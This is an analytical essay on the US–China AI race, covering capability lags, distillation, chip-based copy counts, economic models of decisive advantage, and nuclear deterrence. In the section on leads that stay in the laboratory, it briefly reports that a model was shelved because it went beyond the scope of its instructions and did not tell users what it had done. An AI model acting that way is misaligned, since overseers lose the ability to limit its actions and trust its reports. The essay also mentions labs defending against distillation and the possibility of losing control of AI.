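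Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, makes the strongest claim for the economic value of cheap models. He argues that once good AI is cheap and plentiful, the advantage shifts from whoever builds the best model to whoever uses AI best across an economy. He thinks China is already using "good enough" AI this way. By his figures, recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times.

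In its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, China's State Council set a goal for more than 70 percent of potential users to adopt new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure adoption, and a company can install an agent without producing more.

Evidence of progress has the same weakness, because downloads and daily users measure how many people have tried a model, not what it did for output. Some of the growth is also outside China, since MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad, according to Graylin. American businesses can benefit from cheap Chinese AI too, because open-weight models are available to everyone. Graylin mentions that the American company Cursor built a coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them,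 which would make AI Plus an attempt to fix that weakness.

China also needs enough chips to serve all these users. Zhipu told investors that a shortage of computing power was holding back its growth and hurting service at busy times, Ekonomim reports. Cheap models need less computing power per task, but running them in every factory and office would still take a lot of it.

### Systems that can do whole jobs

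Older technologies spread slowly, largely because people had to reorganize their work to use them. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building. Current AI often requires a similar effort, because someone has to split a job into parts, connect the model to the right data and decide who checks the results.

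A system that could do a whole job might avoid much of this, because firms already know how to hire people, instruct them and review their work. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a "drop-in remote worker" would be far easier to adopt than today's models. He thought firms might still be struggling to fit weaker models into their work when such a system arrived, so AI's economic value could jump. This is consistent with Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI able to take over research jobs could take over many others.

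In the claims example, if a more capable system could learn the firm's procedures by itself and cut the starting cost from $200,000 to $20,000, the firm would recover its money in under three months, even at $1 per claim, ten times the weak model's price. The work saved before the first claim would justify the higher price.

As in research, the tasks left to people limit how much automation can raise output. By the weak-link formula, automating 95 percent of a job can raise output at most twentyfold, so a lead that lets AI do the last 5 percent could be worth more than any improvement in how it does the other 95 percent.

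Programming offers some evidence for this reply. It is the work that AI agents come closest to doing from start to finish, and Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, largely from demand for AI programming, which is faster than electricity ever spread. But programmers were unusually easy customers because they already worked on computers, could test the results and knew how to install new tools.

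Even a much better system may not be able to take on other work. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs without the regulator's permission, and a firm may not want to give an outside company's model access to all its records. Products can also need constant adaptation. According to Peterson, the robot maker Figure stopped relying on OpenAI because it needed models built specifically for its robots, while OpenAI had many other priorities. Figure chose to build its own models in 2025, though a more general model might remove the need for specialized ones.

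## How long a lead lasts and who can run the most copies

A better model gives its owner exclusive capabilities only until a rival's model is as good. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that, in the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models took about four months to match the best closed models. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score used earlier to compare AI researchers. A similar analysis in October 2025 found a lag of three months.

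Comparisons between countries give a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months in December 2026, while Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports estimates of three to six months. The gap may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could reach nine months as the United States tightens export controls and American labs make their models harder to copy.

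Newspapers often report the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites 2.7 percent, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3 percent. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI don't last, partly on the grounds that the gap fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

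The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the March ratings behind it as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent gap is nearly meaningless, because adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink it to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. Votes on chat answers are also probably weak evidence of who could write a browser exploit.

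The estimated lead in months may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public benchmarks. Epoch AI also dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

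### Months of lag and size of advantage

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. A follower four months behind would trail by 2 points at the slower rate and nearly 5 at the faster one. In the formula for AI research given earlier, each point is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more inference compute, so the follower would need 1.3 to 1.8 times the leader's compute to offset the smaller gap and two to four times as much to offset the larger one.

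The measured gap is even bigger. The four-month gap that Edwards and Emberson found corresponded to an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that new models arrive in jumps. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points grows at once, but the lag in months grows only as time passes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves fitted to both sides' scores. On a curve that rises 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals a lag of nearly seven months.

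A four-month lag would matter much more if AI research accelerated. At five times the current pace, it would amount to about 23 points, more than the 16 that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. A government that expects to stay only four months behind could then face systems that do kinds of work its own can't. But followers would have AI researchers too, so their lag in months might shrink.

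### How followers catch up

The easiest useful thing for a follower to learn from a leader is that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several labs also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1. Researchers also spread ideas between labs when they change jobs and gossip.

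A second route is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Frontier labs now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that work. A follower can skip most of the failed attempts by copying the solutions. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

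Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, had spread from universities into industry. But *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Straits Times article that carries the review, notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

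The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up. ChinaTalk explains that top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the observed lag. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so the close match may be partly luck.

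If the lead grows logarithmically with the compute advantage, each doubling of that advantage adds a bit over three months. American labs could then give up half their compute and lose only a quarter of their 13-month lead.

Distillation may already be getting harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Both companies benefit if people believe these claims, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers in China that provide access to Claude. Programming is especially hard to protect, because the model edits code and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer can record the edits and tests and check whether they worked.

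Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier labs pay a premium for new practice tasks and datasets, which the sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply months later. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following the leader is worth more to Chinese labs than the 6.5 months IFP gives. Another explanation is that Chinese labs use compute more efficiently, but ChinaTalk doubts this because labs with more compute can run more experiments and so probably find more efficient methods too.

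A rival that stole the leader's model weights (the numbers that training produces) could match the leader's model almost immediately. But it would still need chips to run the model, and with a sixteenth of the leader's inference compute, it could run only a sixteenth as many copies.

None of these routes lets a follower overtake the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distilling Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. Another outlet reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. A six-month lead could therefore last for years, even though followers match each model within six months.

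### The falling price of a fixed capability

As rivals catch up, the price of a given level of capability drops. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

The size of the price drop depends on whether it is measured per token or per finished task. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at a price per token 20 percent lower. But on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the newer model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens, less than half as many if the mix of input and output stayed about the same. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues in Engadget's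 *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* that buyers really want to know the price per task.

Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI also compared whole tasks by asking seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly apart from occasional design errors. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) gives the costs.

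| Model | Developer | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | $48.99 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | $11.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI (US) | $4.35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba (China) | $4.08 |

The task was easy for most of the models, so the test doesn't show how costs compare on harder ones.

Neither the price per token nor the price per task measures how many copies a side can run, because both include the seller's profit.

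### Counting the copies

People who compare one brilliant system with many cheap ones usually assume that the follower has the many. Whether it does depends on chips:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{inference compute}}{\text{compute per copy}}$$

Suppose the leader has 500 chips and needs ten to run each copy of its model, while the follower has 100 chips and needs one per copy. The follower can then run 100 copies and the leader only 50, even though the leader has five times as many chips.

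But the leader can split its chips between models. If it also has a model as good as the follower's that needs no more chips per copy, it can match the follower by running 100 copies on 100 chips, and use its other 400 chips to run 40 copies of its best model. If the follower publishes its weights, the leader can download them and use the follower's model. A follower with fewer chips can therefore run more copies than the leader only as long as the leader allows it.

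The actual ratio of American to Chinese AI chips is uncertain. Kahl's figures of roughly 70 and 10 percent of the world's AI compute make it seven to one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say the two countries control about 90 percent between them, compared with 80 percent in Kahl's figures. 80,000 Hours gives the United States about 16 times China's AI computing power, but ChinaTalk attributes that ratio to the top labs alone, so it may not hold for the countries as a whole. Projected spending supports the lower ratio. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to one.

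The compute per copy varies even more between models. In AISI's comparison of long cyber operations, running Claude Opus cost 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 and 71 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro. If those prices reflected computing power (they probably exaggerate the difference, since sellers' profit margins differ), and both sides spent the same share of their chips on inference, the follower could run this many copies for each of the leader's:

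| Leader's advantage in chips | Follower runs GLM-5.2 (1.8 times cheaper) | Follower's model is 10 times cheaper | Follower runs DeepSeek V4-Pro (71 times cheaper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.36 | 2 | 14 |
| 7 times | 0.26 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 16 times | 0.11 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

China could plausibly run more copies of a very cheap model than the United States could of its best one. If China ran a model nearer the frontier, it would have fewer copies than the United States, and each would still be weaker. The comparison also depends on how much of its compute each country uses for inference. If the leader uses a quarter and the follower uses half, a 16-fold advantage in total compute becomes an eightfold advantage in inference compute.

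Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing power and AI policy, argues that compute is America's real advantage. One reason to agree is that a rival can copy a method or distil a model in months, while building a chip industry takes years. More compute also allows more experiments, more training runs and more copies of a model. Anthropic similarly claims that Chinese labs have world-class talent but lack chips, though it competes with those labs and wants stricter export controls.

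Chinese companies have had trouble running their own models. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it admitted that the service was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that this is one reason Chinese labs publish their weights, since companies elsewhere can then run the models on their own chips. Publishing the weights spreads the models widely, but many of the copies run in American data centres, where China could not use them in a conflict.

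Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and ChinaTalk expects that Chinese labs could soon lose the compute they rent abroad. Chinese chipmakers could eventually make up the shortfall. Until then, the case that China leads in wide adoption is stronger than the case that it can run more copies.

### Cheap models from the leaders

OpenAI already sells both kinds of model. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as its predecessor and a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra in September. On LifeVal, a test of everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. OpenAI designed and ran that test, and a cheaper model should do best on everyday tasks. Still, in November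 OpenAI's customers could get September's best performance on everyday tasks for far less money.

GPT-5.6 Luna built the coffee shop for about a third of what Kimi K3 cost. A frontier lab can make cheap models like Luna partly by distilling its own best model, and it can do this before anyone else. A capability lead therefore also helps a lab run more copies.

Leaders lose some customers to cheaper models. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that runs large groups of AI agents, moved most of its work to a model from China's MiniMax and cut its monthly bill from $1 million to $100,000. Its founder told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic's models if cost weren't a problem.

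### Leads that stay in the laboratory

A better model helps only the people who can use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations first and trained it to refuse advanced cyber tasks. Approved defenders can apply for fuller access through a programme called Daybreak. GPT-6.2 has even stricter safeguards, which OpenAI says may interfere with some legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). For an ordinary company's security team, a weaker open-weight model that will attempt the job may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

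In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model didn't stay within the scope of its instructions or tell users what it had done well enough. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, and that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Two months is more than a quarter of a seven-month lead, but customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement between the two versions.

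Governments can withhold models too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. An ally that relies on someone else's more capable models can lose access to them in a day, but it can keep running an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

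Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily shorten the lead, because the lab can keep using the model for its own research and rivals can't distil a model they can't query. A ChinaTalk article estimates that if American labs held each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. The public would see a smaller gap, because it would be comparing China's newest models with older American ones. The delay would hurt the leader's customers, including its own army and network defenders, who would spend those six months with a weaker system than the one the lab has.

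## From a capability lead to strategic advantage

A lead of a few months brings lasting power only if its owner can use it to get further ahead before rivals catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when this could happen between two economies. The model separates how good a country's AI is from how much the country uses it, so it can compare a country that has better AI with one that uses more of it. The paper defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that is self-reinforcing and that the follower can no longer offset through its own policies.

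### Quality and use in one formula

Sytsma compares income per person in a leading country and a following one:

$$\Delta y=\alpha\,\Delta\kappa+(1-\alpha)(\Delta x+\Delta z)$$

Here $\Delta y$ is the gap in income, $\Delta\kappa$ the gap in capital, $\Delta x$ the gap in the quality of technology and $\Delta z$ the gap in deployment, meaning how much work AI adds across the economy. The constant $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which he sets at 0.3. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

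If the countries have equal capital, the income gap depends only on $\Delta x+\Delta z$. A country with twice the quality then earns the same income as a rival with twice the deployment.

Doubling effective labor takes more than twice as many AI workers because Sytsma counts human and AI labor together. Suppose a country has one AI worker per person, and each does as much as a human, so its effective labor is 2 per person. A rival needs three AI workers per person to reach 4, so the substitution ratio is 3. The ratio falls towards 2 as the number of AI workers per person rises.

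The formula also implies that enough deployment can always make up for lower quality. Sytsma assumes that AI in both countries can replace human labor perfectly, which leaves out any task that only the better system can do. That may be a fair simplification for ordinary output once both sides have AGI, but much of the disagreement about new weapons is over whether only the better system could develop them.

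### How the gaps grow or close

Three equations describe how the gaps in quality, deployment and hardware ($\Delta h$) change over time:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt}=\phi+\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt}=\xi+\rho\,\Delta x+\lambda_z\Delta z-\tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt}=\psi+\mu\,\Delta y+\lambda_h\Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
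|---|---|---|
| $\phi,\ \xi,\ \psi$ | The leader's temporary head start in quality, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| $\lambda_x$ | How fast a quality lead grows by itself (positive) or fades (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | The same for a deployment lead | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | The same for a hardware lead | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider use improves quality | 0 to 1 |
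| $\rho$ | How much better quality widens use | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How much a higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A quality lead fades when rivals copy the leader, and it grows by itself when better AI speeds up AI research. The $\beta$ term represents learning by doing, in which companies find and fix weaknesses in systems that many people use. Capital either adjusts immediately or builds up gradually through saving and investment. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop quality and deployment from widening it.

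### Better AI against wider use

Suppose one country leads by $g$ in quality and trails by $g$ in deployment. The two have equal capital and plenty of hardware, and any temporary head start is over, so their incomes are equal. Sytsma doesn't work through this case, but adding his first two equations gives

$$\frac{d(\Delta x+\Delta z)}{dt}=g\left[(\lambda_x+\rho)-(\lambda_z+\beta)\right]$$

The country with better AI pulls ahead at first only if

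$$\lambda_x+\rho>\lambda_z+\beta$$

The left side adds the rate at which a quality lead grows by itself to the boost that quality gives to deployment. The right side is the same sum for a deployment lead and its boost to quality. If the two boosts are equally strong, the country whose kind of lead fades more slowly wins. As long as hardware stays plentiful and these strengths don't change, the country that pulls ahead stays ahead, although the gap may later shrink.

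Small differences in these values can change which country pulls ahead. If a quality lead fades at a rate of 0.15 a year, a deployment lead fades at 0.20, and both boosts are 0.5, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.30. If one country has twice the quality and the other has twice the deployment, the one with better AI starts to pull ahead by about 2.4 percent of income a year. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the same advantage to the country with wider deployment instead.

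If each value is drawn uniformly from Sytsma's ranges, the condition holds about 74 percent of the time. Most of the margin over 50 percent comes from cases where better AI speeds up its own improvement. With only negative values of $\lambda_x$, the figure falls to about 57 percent. Nobody has measured $\beta$ or $\rho$ for AGI, so these percentages depend on his choice of ranges and don't estimate how likely the condition is to hold in practice.

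The hardware term also holds back only the leader, when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. No similar limit applies to a follower with too few chips, so in these equations a country with weaker AI could spread it through every factory without running short of chips. China probably couldn't do that at present.

### What the simulations found

Even a quality lead that fades by itself can become lasting if a feedback loop outruns the fading. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

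$$\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z$$

If both kinds of lead fade at 0.2 a year, boosts of just over 0.2 each are enough to outweigh the fading. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over, in which higher income buys chips, the chips allow wider use, and wider use improves quality. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader that can afford to expand faster than its rival.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations over 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader and follower were on course to converge. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the remaining runs, the gap widened slowly, and the leader ended up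 about 30 percent richer on average.

Self-reinforcing quality was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In the other 82, the gap came from reinvestment in hardware in 80 runs and from the loop between quality and use alone in two.

A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent after a 3-month head start to 62 percent after a 24-month one. Because the equations are linear, an unstable loop magnifies any lead, and a longer head start mainly makes the gap enormous sooner.

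These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew each value evenly from its range, and five-eighths of the range for $\lambda_x$ lies above zero, so his choice of range made quality self-reinforcing in about 62 percent of the runs. He got the upper limit of 0.5 from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. He then assumed that half of that progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

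Another weakness of that derivation is that it estimates how many units the gap would grow each year, whereas $\lambda_x$ measures growth per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's quality is about 2.7 times the follower's. They can differ greatly when the initial lead is small.

Sytsma also notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but stay finite instead of growing without limit. Distillation and imitation probably work this way to some extent, because a follower far behind has more to copy. His model also leaves out loss of control. An extension of the model in which AI replaces people only imperfectly can still produce lasting advantage.

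The simulations are more useful for identifying what to watch, which is how fast a lead feeds back into research. A short lead could become permanent if this happens fast enough, while even a long one could disappear if it doesn't. The evidence on AI research described earlier leaves both outcomes possible.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma cites Tom Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) for the argument that faster growth could give a country strategic dominance in practice through economic size alone, without it having to attack anyone.

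An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. It would produce half of the world's output after about five years and 90 percent after about 14. If the others get good enough AI to grow 20 percent a year, reaching those shares would take the leader about 14 and 41 years. The leader grows at the same rate in both cases. The difference comes from how much of the technology its rivals can use, including cheap models slightly behind the frontier.

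A country with 90 percent of the world's output could buy far more weapons than everyone else combined, but a much poorer rival with nuclear weapons could respond to an attack with unacceptable damage. Sytsma says his concept doesn't imply coercive dominance, and that institutions, deterrence and political choices determine whether wealth becomes power over others.

### How large a gap domination would take

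Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea, common among people who expect AGI to bring domination, that whoever first crosses some capability threshold will dominate everyone below it. They imagine numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If domination requires a large gap, being first to reach any one level does little to secure it.

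The time this takes depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose AI now advances one level every two months, so a seven-month lead is three and a half levels. If the leader's research becomes five times as fast and the follower's doesn't speed up, the gap reaches 15 levels after about six months. If both become five times as fast and the follower stays seven months behind, the gap settles at 17.5 levels. But if the follower speeds up enough to keep the gap at three and a half levels, the leader never gets 15 levels ahead, however advanced its AI becomes.

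A follower doesn't have to rely on its own research during those months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels for AI companies, the highest of which would withstand the most determined attacks by the best-resourced states. They report that companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A state that expects to fall hopelessly behind could steal the leading model, or sabotage or fire missiles at the data centre running it.

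A very fast intelligence explosion might open the gap before a rival could do any of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and that control gets harder as development speeds up. This is a good reason to doubt that the winning government would end up in charge, but the rival could still lose to a system that nobody controls.

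*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions under which superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. First, it would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. Second, it would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman distinguish superintelligence from AGI, which might benefit a state mainly by spreading through its economy. In that case, the state wouldn't need to be the first to develop it.

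Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could also emerge from gradual progress, without a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely, because losing states would see the result coming and have time to steal the technology or attack. Their reply is convincing if rivals can see the leader's progress, but weaker if the leader keeps its best systems inside the laboratory. However, they doubt that a state could hide the energy use, supply chains and researchers of so large a project.

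### Whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power can deter attack as long as some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Rodriguez summarises the fear that AI could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons, leaving it unable to strike back. In 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), she interviews the two national security specialists, who say that such a breakthrough could make a state "unrivalled" in its power to threaten and dominate others. However, they think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

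As with Mitre's first cyber strike, almost complete success against a rival's nuclear weapons may not be enough. If the rival has 100 weapons and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survives is only 0.6 percent. Even at 99 percent per weapon, at least one survives in nearly two cases out of three.

Missile defence could partly make up for an imperfect first strike. If the strike destroys each weapon with 99 percent probability and interceptors stop 90 percent of those launched afterwards, the chance that nothing gets through is about 90 percent. But the attacking government would still face a one-in-ten chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory, and it couldn't test the whole operation beforehand.

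Failures may also have a common cause. If the attacker's AI has a 95 percent chance of identifying every launcher correctly and otherwise misidentifies them all, the attack has a 95 percent chance of total success and a 5 percent chance of bringing full retaliation.

Pimpale (2026) gives more weight to the danger. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction, the expectation that each side's surviving weapons would destroy an attacker. Military planners have long considered a strike on an enemy's nuclear forces, and a successful one could start and end a war between great powers within hours. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to faster attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

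AI could also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Cheap systems might be useful for this. If a defender hides each launcher among nine convincing decoys, the attacker has to tell them apart or destroy ten times as many objects. A more capable AI might recognise the decoys, but only if its sensors detect a difference.

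A modest capability lead seems unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, but a very large one might. Finding submarines and stopping missiles would probably also require sensors and interceptors, and a rival could respond while factories built them. A cyberattack on command systems needs the least construction, so it best fits the sudden leap in capability that Katzke and Futerman describe. But it would still have to stop every unit able to retaliate.

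### When a rival expects to lose

A lead can start a war even if the lead would never have become decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival might make a limited attack on data centres and chip factories if it believed that superintelligence would soon leave it unable to defend itself. The rival would have to attack before the system was finished. In a war game they cite, countries that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

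They think a state could avoid a serious risk of such an attack in only three situations. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, which would remove the reason to race. It might keep the project secret. Or its rivals might believe that they could win the race themselves, which requires a contest too close to leave time for safety. Better security could stop a rival from keeping up by stealing the leader's work, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

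Threats of sabotage might keep states from racing to dominate through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and keep physical attacks as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none should make such a bid.

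Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the arrangement would last. Better algorithms and distributed computing would gradually reduce the need for large data centres, which are the obvious targets. Better security could also make sabotage harder and leave missiles as the only option. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. States must also all believe that crossing some line would bring an attack, even though the line keeps moving as AI improves.

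*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Restraint depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer restraint but each would race if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

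With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident of that. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The payoffs are invented, but they show why people who expect a decisive advantage find restraint hard to trust. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same expectation makes racing more dangerous, because it raises the risks of war and of losing control.

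Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs support restraint less than their conclusion suggests. They give a state 3 points if it races alone or if both states hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing therefore does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their case depends on the further claims that holding back makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings extra benefits.

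Exercises with policymakers suggest how much these beliefs matter. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that its researchers have run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

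Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the US government to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Many wanted a way to find out quickly whether the advantage would last.

Six discussions of a fictional crisis can't predict what a real government would do, and Rich Girven of RAND says the series is meant to help people prepare, not to make predictions. Participants who already favored confrontation may also have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. Still, the participants disagreed about the value of a lead that nobody had yet measured, and a real government would probably have to decide under the same uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly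 says that beliefs about technological progress can affect the risks countries take when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

### What each view recommends

A government that expects a short lead to become decisive has strong reasons to guard and extend it. It would protect model weights, limit rivals' access to chips and their ability to distill its models, and reserve much of its computing power for AI research. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from keeping a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

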